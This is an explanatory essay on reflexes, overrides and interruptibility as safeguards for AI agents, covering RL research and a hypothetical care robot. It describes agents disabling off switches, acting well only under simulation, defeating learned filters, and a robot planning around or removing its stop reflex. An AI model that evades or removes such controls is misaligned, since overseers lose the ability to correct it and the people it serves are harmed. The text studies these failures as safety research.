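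Fear can make an agent lose reward as well as time. In a T-shaped maze, the larger reward lay beyond a patch of painful squares and was still slightly the better choice after accounting for the pain and delay. An agent without fear went to each side about equally often. As Mahajan and colleagues raised the fixed weight on fear, the agent learned less about the value of the painful side and increasingly settled for the smaller reward. They regard this as a soft upper limit on losses. Where one accident could destroy the agent, it may be reasonable to miss some rewards.

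Fear can also increase the harm. In another simulation, the agent started in a painful place and could either stay still or escape to a goal. With a constant fear of moving, it often stayed and kept being hurt, much as some rats freeze when they need to move to avoid a shock. The flexible agent escaped. When Mahajan and colleagues moved the goal halfway through training, it also coped better than an agent with ω fixed at 0.5, which stuck to its old behaviour.

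These results depend on a good deal of preparation. The agent learned its withdrawal movements through earlier training in the same grid, with punishments only, as a stand-in for evolution. A new machine in an unfamiliar place would not have this training. Mahajan and colleagues also searched for a suitable κ for each environment, and claim only that some flexible setting improves the trade-off. They started Ω at zero, so the agent had no fear response until it met an unexpected outcome.

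The response is also weakest when the agent finds its surroundings predictable, even if they are dangerous. This suits an agent that is exploring, because by then it has learned where the pain is and can avoid it without relying on the response. But this would be a weakness in a safeguard. The response would influence a machine less as the machine became more competent, and would do little to restrain one that knew exactly what harm it was about to cause.

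To see whether people adjust their fear in this way, Mahajan and colleagues had 28 volunteers touch or back away from virtual jellyfish, which could give them real electric shocks. Each of four colours appeared 60 times. For two colours, the right movement avoided the shock 80 per cent of the time. For the other two, movement made no difference in the first half and began to matter in the second. The volunteers received 89 shocks on average, compared with the 120 expected from guessing.

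Direct measures of choices and reaction times showed no significant drop in the urge to withdraw as the outcomes became more controllable. The support for a flexible fear weight comes from comparing models of the choices. On a score where lower is better, a model with no fear scored 7,960, a model with a fixed fear weight scored 7,948, and a model with a flexible weight scored 7,864. But uncertainty only decreased during the experiment, so any influence that faded with practice might have fitted about as well. Mahajan and colleagues also accept that an agent with no separate fear system could behave similarly if it gave more weight to punishment.

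### When the executed action is not the chosen one

In the fear model, the learned values may favour one action while fear leads the agent to take another. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study how learning is affected when something can change an agent's action before it is carried out. They distinguish the chosen action, which the learned policy selects, from the executed action, which results after any change made by a safety filter, a human supervisor or a damaged motor. A hardwired reflex that overrides the chosen action would also fit this description.

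Orseau and Armstrong had earlier studied robots that humans interrupt, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and someone then has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its owners still want it to fetch the boxes and never intended the shutdowns to teach it anything. Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to keep learning as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, so that it neither avoids nor seeks interruptions.

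Whether it does so depends on a detail of the learning rule. After each step, the robot updates the value of the action it has just executed. The new value is the reward plus γ times the value of a next action, and the rules differ in which next action they use:

- Q-learning uses the best next action, whether or not the robot gets to take it.
- Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the next action that the robot executes.
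- Safe Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call virtual Sarsa, uses the next action that the robot would have chosen for itself.

A fourth approach, reward maximisation, ignores these step-by-step values. It tries whole policies and keeps the one that earns the most total reward. Evolution strategies, for example, vary a policy at random and select the better versions.

### A robot at a crossing

Suppose a delivery robot starts in square S. People walk in the next square, X, and the goal is just beyond it. The robot can drive fast across X for a reward of 10, cross it slowly for 8, or detour around it for 6, with no discounting (γ = 1). If the robot chooses to cross fast, an override stops it 90 per cent of the time and it gets no reward. The override fails the other 10 per cent of the time, so the average reward for choosing to cross fast is 1.

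| Learning rule | Choice at S | Choice in X | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or safe Sarsa | Enter X | Cross fast | 1 |
| Sarsa | Take the detour | Would cross fast | 6 |
| Reward maximisation | Enter X | Cross slowly | 8 |

The Q-learner never learns to avoid the fast crossing. When the override stops the robot, the learner records the zero as the value of stopping. The value of crossing fast stays at 10 because it comes only from the times the robot got across. Entering X is then also valued at 10, because Q-learning uses the value of the best action that could follow. Safe Sarsa reaches the same values because it uses the value of the robot's own choice.

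Sarsa also wrongly values the fast crossing at 10 once the robot is inside X. But it bases the value of entering X on the action the robot actually executes there, which is usually a stop. Entering X is therefore worth only 1, so the robot learns to take the detour and avoid the place where the override operates. Maximising reward would instead mean choosing the slow crossing, which does not trigger the override and has an average total of 8, compared with 6 for the detour and 1 for the fast crossing.

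Langlois and Everitt distinguish these two ways of responding. An agent with an adversarial state incentive steers towards situations where the override restricts it less, for example by hiding from a supervisor. An agent with an adversarial policy incentive changes its choices to avoid triggering the override. In their analysis, Sarsa has only the first incentive, reward maximisation has both, and Q-learning and safe Sarsa have neither.

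The word "adversarial" can mislead, because the designer may have wanted the robot to learn to avoid the override. If crossing slowly is safe for pedestrians, the reward maximiser has learned the intended behaviour. If crossing slowly is just as dangerous and the override detects only speed, the robot has found a workaround. The learning process is the same in both cases, but only in the first does the trigger cover everything it should.

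### The price of ignoring an override

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and safe Sarsa converge on the best policy for a world without interruptions. Langlois and Everitt extend this to any change to the action, including changes that depend on the agent's whole policy. They also prove that ordinary Sarsa converges if its equations have a solution, though sometimes there is none. Safe Sarsa ignores the override even though it learns about the policy it is following. This is a counterexample to the earlier view of some researchers that the important difference was between agents that learn about their own policy and agents that learn about another one.

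They also tested the algorithms in two small grids. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and safe Sarsa left the switch alone, while Sarsa and an evolution strategy disabled it. In the other grid, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its movements became random. Q-learning and safe Sarsa, which had left the switch alone, drank the whisky, while Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it.

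Both results have the same cause. An agent that does not notice changes to its actions ignores those caused by drunkenness as well as those made by its supervisor. A designer can correct the behaviour in both grids by having the agent record the action it chose before the whisky altered it, so that it treats drunkenness as part of its environment. But the designer then has to decide in advance which interference the agent should learn about. In a third test, where a supervisor simulated the agent before letting it act, the evolution strategy learned to behave well only in the simulation.

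Because the agent is blind to the override, it also learns nothing from it. The Q-learner at the crossing will always try to drive fast, so the pedestrians' safety depends on the override working every time. An agent that adapts to the override needs it less often but has a reason to get around it. A designer can use the theorems to predict which kind of agent a given learning rule will produce, but they do not provide a rule that would lead an agent to adopt the override's purpose as its own.

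An agent that ignores interruptions cannot prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that people switch off at 2 a.m. every night. It should not resist, but before then it should finish or secure whatever it is doing. They leave this problem open and suggest that it may need a completely different solution.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs for these algorithms apply to agents that keep a table of values for a finite number of situations and try every action in each situation infinitely often. A robot can't meet this condition if some actions would destroy it. Built-in responses can also limit how often an agent tries each action, as in the fear model. Its agents learned their action values by Q-learning, so fear should not affect those values in the long run. But a very fearful agent spent most of its time on the painless route and learned less about the value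 of the others.

The need to try everything also limits the override. If it always succeeded, the agent might never learn what the blocked action leads to, so Orseau and Armstrong let interruptions fail at random, with a probability that falls over time. Under one schedule they prove sufficient, the failure rate after t steps is c/log(t), where c is a constant of at most 1. With c at 1, about 7 per cent of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. A smaller c means fewer failures but also fewer chances for the agent to learn.

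In the grids, the designer also specifies exactly which squares hurt and when the override applies. A real machine would have to recognise danger from cameras or other sensors, often using a learned trigger, which can be fooled. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions. The theorems describe what an agent learns under a given override and do not cover triggers that miss the danger.

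Most of these agents don't plan. A planner whose model included the override at the crossing could calculate the averages of 1, 8 and 6 before its first move, and would cross slowly. If its model left out the override, it would choose the fast crossing, as the Q-learner does.

Orseau and Armstrong do cover one very capable planner, an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself. They prove that a designer can repeatedly interrupt this agent without teaching it to resist, at least on average over a long enough time. The proof treats interruptions as part of the agent, so they change which action it takes but not the effects of any action. The agent plans with models of its environment, and none of those models includes its override.

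## Arguments about hardwired reflexes as safeguards in brain-like AGI

A brain-like AGI would probably find out about its override, unlike Orseau and Armstrong's idealised planner. People learn that they gag when something touches the back of the throat, and a machine that learned about itself in the same way would discover what triggers its own reflexes. It is unclear whether a reflex could protect people from a machine that knows about it.

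Whether hardwired reflexes could serve as safeguards in brain-like AGI depends on how the machine's hardwired and learned parts connect. Steven Byrnes describes these connections in the human brain in his series on brain-like AGI, which he revised in 2026. He presents this as his own view rather than settled neuroscience.

### Reactions that need no learning

Byrnes estimates that the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. Its output is useless early in life and improves only with experience. The Steering Subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from the start. Byrnes compares the Steering Subsystem to the part of a tax program that spells out specific rules case by case.

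Some of these rules produce movement directly. In mice, a brainstem circuit apparently detects a dark shape expanding in the upper part of the visual field, which often means a bird is diving. The detection triggers a second circuit that makes the mouse run, without any help from the Learning Subsystem.

The cortex might eventually learn to recognise hawks much better than the brainstem does. But it learns from scratch, so the genome can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent hawks, or connect them to the circuit for running away. Byrnes argues that this is why the brainstem needs its own visual system, the superior colliculus. Hardwired reactions are also limited to triggers that an innate detector can pick out, such as an expanding shape. No such detector exists for debts, so an engineer who wanted to give a brain-like AGI a reflex against cheating people would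 face the same limit.

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, offer some support for the division. Recent atlases of the mouse brain show that the hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep regions contain the greatest variety of neurons, while the cortex mostly repeats the same types. One would expect this pattern if the deep regions held many special-purpose circuits and the cortex ran a general learning algorithm. But the paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Chen and Macosko also credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems, so the paper is not independent confirmation of his interpretation.

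### Learned cues that bring a reflex forward

A golfer who keeps getting hit in the face by balls half a second after someone shouts "Fore!" will soon flinch at the shout. In *Intro to brain like AGI safety 4 the short term predictor*, Byrnes attributes this to a learning circuit that predicts a signal a fraction of a second before it arrives.

The circuit receives context signals from elsewhere in the brain about anything that might be relevant, such as sounds, sights and the knowledge that a game of golf is going on. It also receives a supervisor signal whenever flinching turns out to have been warranted. Its output can trigger the flinch. In Byrnes's simplest version, the circuit connects its output to context signals that tend to be active about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor signal. After enough painful hits, the shout activates the output, and the golfer flinches before the ball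 arrives.

This is faster than learning by trial and error, because the supervisor signal gives the correct output, while a penalty only shows that something went wrong. The predictor can also learn cues that no ancestor encountered, such as the low roof of a particular cave, and it can use learned concepts. A hardwired trigger can do neither, but it works before the first injury. Byrnes sees no need to choose, since a brain can have both.

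Thoughts can act as context too. In Byrnes's example, someone imagines kittens shivering in the rain and begins to cry. A predictor can learn that such thoughts come before tears, even though the link is not innate. The person can then use the thought to cry on purpose. Learning therefore allows more things to trigger an involuntary response and gives the person some control over it.

### Hardwired evaluation of plans

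A reflex controls a movement that is about to happen, but hardwired circuitry can also influence plans for next week. In Byrnes's account, the Learning Subsystem first produces a thought, which might be a plan. Learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, then respond to it. He guesses that there are hundreds or thousands of these predictors. Each one estimates a particular signal in the Steering Subsystem, such as a sweet taste or goosebumps.

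Their estimates form a scorecard that hardwired circuits can process without access to the plan's meaning. These circuits combine the scorecard with information about the body, such as pain or hunger, to produce a valence, an overall rating of the thought as good or bad. A thought with positive valence persists and can lead to action, while a thought with negative valence gives way to another.

One Thought Assessor estimates the valence itself. The hardwired circuits can accept this estimate or substitute their own, which Byrnes calls "override mode". The substitution changes how good a plan seems but does not directly control movement, so it differs from a reflex that stops a plan. Byrnes uses override mode to explain why the rats suddenly approached the salt lever. Their learned estimate rated approaching it as bad, but the hardwired circuits replaced that estimate because the body now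 needed salt and a Thought Assessor predicted some.

Hardwired evaluation can discourage a plan without preventing it. Byrnes imagines someone who feels sick while phoning a bakery to order a cake for next week. The plan leads to a prediction of eating, which hardwired circuits rate as bad because of the nausea. But the learned estimate of how good the cake will be may outweigh this rating. Or the caller may think of the same phone call as something a person with good foresight would do, which is a different thought with a different scorecard and perhaps a better rating.

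Byrnes compares the two subsystems to gears in one machine and warns against treating them as rival agents. The Steering Subsystem has no goals for the future and no understanding of the world, and the Learning Subsystem can't sustain a thought that the hardwired circuits rate as bad. A brain-like AGI's plan to get around one of its reflexes would also need a good rating from hardwired circuits.

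### A robot that stops when someone is distressed

Suppose engineers use this design for a robot that looks after Mrs Jones, a frail woman, at home. They add a distress detector that responds to screams, sobs and pained faces, and connect it to the motors so that the robot stops whenever the detector fires. The detector and this connection do not change with experience. A short-term predictor like the golfer's can trigger the same stop a moment earlier. Byrnes has not proposed such a robot, but he notes that existing tools can easily detect human speech. A rough distress detector seems feasible too.

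The robot's hardwired stop might be a dependable safeguard, a harmful bias, an obstacle that the robot plans around, or mainly a source of training. Only the last view has named supporters, Byrnes and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who apply it to hardwired circuitry in general. The other three views have no known advocates, at least for reflexes in a brain-like AGI.

### A stop that works whatever the robot wants

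Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write an innate drive, even a harmless-sounding one, that would definitely keep an AGI under control. A safeguard that relies on the robot's goals has the same problem, but the hardwired stop does not. The robot's motors still stop even if it has come to value finishing the laundry above anyone's comfort, or has wrongly concluded that the screaming is a joke.

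The circuit is small and fixed, so engineers can test it on thousands of recordings before they sell the robot, and it works on the first day. Animals show that a response can persist against the individual's own interests, as when some pigeons keep pecking even though pecking makes them lose grain.

The trigger is the weak part of this case, because the detector responds to signs of distress and much harm produces none at the time. If the robot gives Mrs Jones the wrong pills, she may feel fine for hours. Even when she screams, the injury has usually begun, so the robot may stop only after her fingers are caught in the door.

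The learned predictor could make the robot stop sooner, but it would weaken as it succeeded, like the prediction that kept the other robot's motor from overheating. The hardwired detector would still work at full strength, so Mrs Jones would still have the later stop.

The robot's goals can also affect what reaches the detector, because the robot decides which room to work in and where to point its cameras. The stop is independent of those goals only once signs of distress have reached the detector.

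### Stopping at the wrong moment

People in distress often need help. A robot that freezes at the sight of a pained face will fail to help someone who is choking.

Chen and Macosko come nearest to a general version of this objection, though they write about innate drives in animals and people. Caribou time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat time their growth by temperature, so climate change has shifted the plants' growth but not the migration. A fixed response works only as long as its cue still indicates what it used to. The robot's cue could easily mislead it in everyday life, such as when an actor sobs on television or Mrs Jones groans through exercises that her physiotherapist prescribed, and a burglar could immobilise it by playing a recording of similar sounds.

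Stopping is also safer at some moments than at others. Biological reflexes have built-in conditions to deal with this. Chen and Macosko point out that swallowing takes account of breathing, so that food does not enter the airway. A comparable stop would let the robot finish lowering Mrs Jones into a chair, or put down a hot pan, before holding still. Each condition makes the stop safer but requires the hardwired circuit to recognise another situation. The circuit then becomes harder to test and loses some of the simplicity that made it seem dependable.

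A defender of the stop can argue that a needless stop usually wastes a few minutes, while failing to stop could kill someone. This is a good argument for a machine that sorts parcels, which can nearly always stand still safely, but a poor one for a care robot, because people often depend on it to keep moving. False alarms might also lead owners to disable the stop, just as people take the batteries out of smoke alarms that go off whenever they make toast.

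### Plans that foresee the stop

The robot's model of the world includes itself, so after a few weeks it can predict that it will freeze if Mrs Jones cries out while it is washing her, and that the washing will then take longer. A plan in which she doesn't cry out is better for almost any goal, so the robot can prefer that plan without any hostility towards her.

Some of these plans are what the engineers hoped for, such as warming the water, working more slowly or asking her what hurts. But the robot could also wait until she has taken a sleeping pill, turn its camera away and play loud music, or leave the job to a machine without the reflex. The stop doesn't fire under any of these plans, so it can't make the robot more likely to choose the gentle ones. Chick No. 3 needed many trials to learn to keep the food cup out of sight, but a planner could find a similar method before making its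 first move.

The timing of hardwired reactions may make this easier. Byrnes thinks that predictions of specific bodily reactions are mostly active in the last few seconds before an event, and that long-term planning depends mostly on overall valence. If the robot worked the same way, it could decide on Monday to bathe Mrs Jones after her pill on Thursday without triggering the stop. He accepts that the more specific predictions have some influence on people's long-term plans, as with the nauseous caller, who could still order the cake.

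He describes a related imbalance in someone on a hunger strike. In his view, the urge to eat and the desire for freedom both come from innate drives, but the desire for freedom draws on far more foresight. So if the striker makes commitments or limits their own future options, they almost certainly do so for the sake of freedom. A reflex is like the hunger in that it can stop the robot's arm now but doesn't take into account what the robot will do later.

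The most thorough workaround is to remove the reflex. Byrnes describes a case where the Learning Subsystem produces the thought of surgically altering the Steering Subsystem, and the hardwired circuits rate this as a very good idea. The circuits apply their rules to the scorecard, and those rules don't necessarily make the thought seem bad, so Byrnes denies that one subsystem has outwitted the other. The robot's stop would not prevent this, because planning to disconnect a wire does not distress anyone.

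This argument assumes that the machine has learned when the stop fires, has a goal that the stop obstructs and can find an easy alternative. A robot early in its training might meet none of these conditions, so the reflex could prevent accidents during that period. Even a capable planner may miss a workaround that begins with a large loss if it prunes its plans as people do. The theorems on modified actions show that some learning rules leave an agent indifferent to having its actions overridden. But a brain-like AGI would also learn by predicting what it senses, so it would have plenty of opportunity to notice the stops.

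### Reflexes that train the learner

Marblestone, in an essay for the magazine Asterisk, describes the Steering Subsystem as a teacher that evolution built into the brain. He gives innate reflexes a modest role, which is to handle what an animal must do before it has had time to learn. Much of the rest of the subsystem rewards things that help an animal long before it reproduces, such as warmth, play and exploration, because an animal that dies can't learn from its failure to survive.

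Marblestone takes one example, laughter, from Byrnes. Hardwired circuits may produce laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe, as when a parent tickles a baby. A Thought Assessor learns to predict the laughter from whatever concepts the child has acquired, so years later a story about an awkward dinner party can set off the same reaction. Learning has then attached a reaction with a crude innate trigger to ideas that the genome could not have specified. Marblestone accepts that the details of this theory are far from validated.

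Whenever the robot detects distress, it could receive a negative learning signal as well as stopping its motors. The Thought Assessors would learn which plans tend to end in distress, so the idea of pulling Mrs Jones's arm would get a bad rating before the robot touched her. The stop would then rarely be triggered, and the robot would have less reason to evade it. Training might also prevent harm that the detector misses. If the robot came to treat her suffering as bad in itself, it might be careful with her pills even though a mistake would not make her scream.

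Byrnes puts much of his hope in giving AGI something like the human social instincts that produce compassion, and he would like to work out how those instincts do it. He observes that high-functioning sociopaths can answer questions about ethics correctly without being moved by the answers, so he doesn't expect an AGI to behave ethically just because it understands ethics. He does not claim that a distress reflex would be enough, and he says how to design such social drives is an unsolved problem.

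A robot could also learn the wrong lesson from a learning signal. Byrnes thinks, to a first approximation, credit or blame goes to whatever the learner is thinking about when the signal arrives. He retells a story from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and took the feeling for love, then discovered she was coming down with flu. The robot might likewise blame the pulling, the bathroom or the fact that its microphone was on. If it learned to avoid the detector's signal instead of the distress, it would have a motive to close the door when Mrs Jones cried, and the workaround problem would then lie in its values rather than in the reflex.

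Marblestone also discusses a suggestion by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that maternal instinct is grounds for optimism because it lets a baby control a far more capable adult. This comparison supports training more than it supports a stop reflex. A baby's cry gives its mother a reason to find out what is wrong, and she can use all her intelligence to help because the cry does not paralyse her. Marblestone thinks Byrnes's framework could turn the suggestion into a research programme, though a speculative one. He warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to an artificial superintelligence.

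### Guardrail objectives inside the planner

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has proposed a different kind of hardwiring. His machine would use a model of the world to predict the results of possible plans, assign each plan a cost, and carry out the one with the lowest cost. Part of the cost would reflect the task, and the rest would come from guardrail objectives that engineers would fix in advance.

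A guardrail objective could lower the score of each of the care robot's plans according to how much distress the robot predicts. Pulling Mrs Jones's arm would then score poorly while the robot was still choosing, so it would pick another way to wash her. The stop reflex, by contrast, acts only when a movement is under way or about to begin, and it doesn't change the plan's score unless the robot learns to expect the delay.

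A guardrail that penalises predicted distress removes one reason for workarounds, because the planner now searches for plans without distress. But the search will also find any plans that avoid the penalty while still doing what the engineers meant to prevent. Giving Mrs Jones a sleeping pill before bathing her involves no predicted distress, so the guardrail would permit that plan and might even favour it. Engineers would have to penalise something closer to harm, which is as hard as specifying the right trigger for a reflex.

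The guardrail also relies on the planner's predictions. If the robot wrongly expects the bath water to be warm, the guardrail won't stop it from lowering Mrs Jones into scalding water. Her scream would trigger the reflex whatever the robot had expected. Engineers could reasonably use both, since the reflex can respond to surprises and the guardrail can rule out plans that would never set off the reflex. In Byrnes's account of the brain, hardwired circuits also evaluate plans using a learned scorecard. A mistake in a learned part can let a harmful plan through in either design.

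### Where animals are a poor guide

The comparison with animals is useful only if AGI is brain-like. Byrnes expects this because he doubts that large language models will reach general intelligence. Marblestone points out that many AI researchers disagree, and that if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain is of little use for AI safety.

A brain-like AGI might be able to remove its own reflexes. A pigeon can't find and cut the brain pathway that makes it peck, but an AGI might be able to inspect its own circuitry, edit it, or make a copy of itself without the reflex. People can already change their own responses a little with drugs. Chen and Macosko discuss GLP-1 drugs, which have shown success in treating addiction and act on hundreds of cell populations in the Steering Subsystem. A drug changes many responses at once, but a software edit could remove one reflex and leave everything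 else alone. No experiment with pigeons or rats tests a reflex in an animal that can remove it. Engineers could put the stop reflex on a separate chip that the robot can't modify, but much of the protection would then come from the robot's limited access to the chip.

Animals also usually benefit from their reflexes, whereas the robot's stop protects somebody else and delays the robot's task nearly every time it fires. Learning and planning would work against the stop throughout the robot's life, so pigeons' persistent pecking may be a poor guide to how long the stop would remain effective.

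Other differences favour the engineers. The genome can't connect a reflex to a learned concept in advance, but engineers could train a network first, find the part that represents distress and wire it to the motors. They might then have to freeze that part or keep checking it, since further learning could change what it represents. They could choose responses that no animal has, such as calling a human supervisor or handing control to a simple program that lowers patients safely. They could also rehearse rare emergencies in simulation and keep the strength of the response constant. In animals, puberty, body fat and social dominance can alter the strength of innate drives, as Chen and Macosko note.

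The same freedom also lets developers choose worse drives. Byrnes expects them to build in whatever drives bring quick results, such as a drive to increase a bank balance, which would work well until the machine became capable of hacking the bank. A safety reflex that interrupted such a machine would cost its owners money each time, and they could remove the reflex more easily than the machine could.
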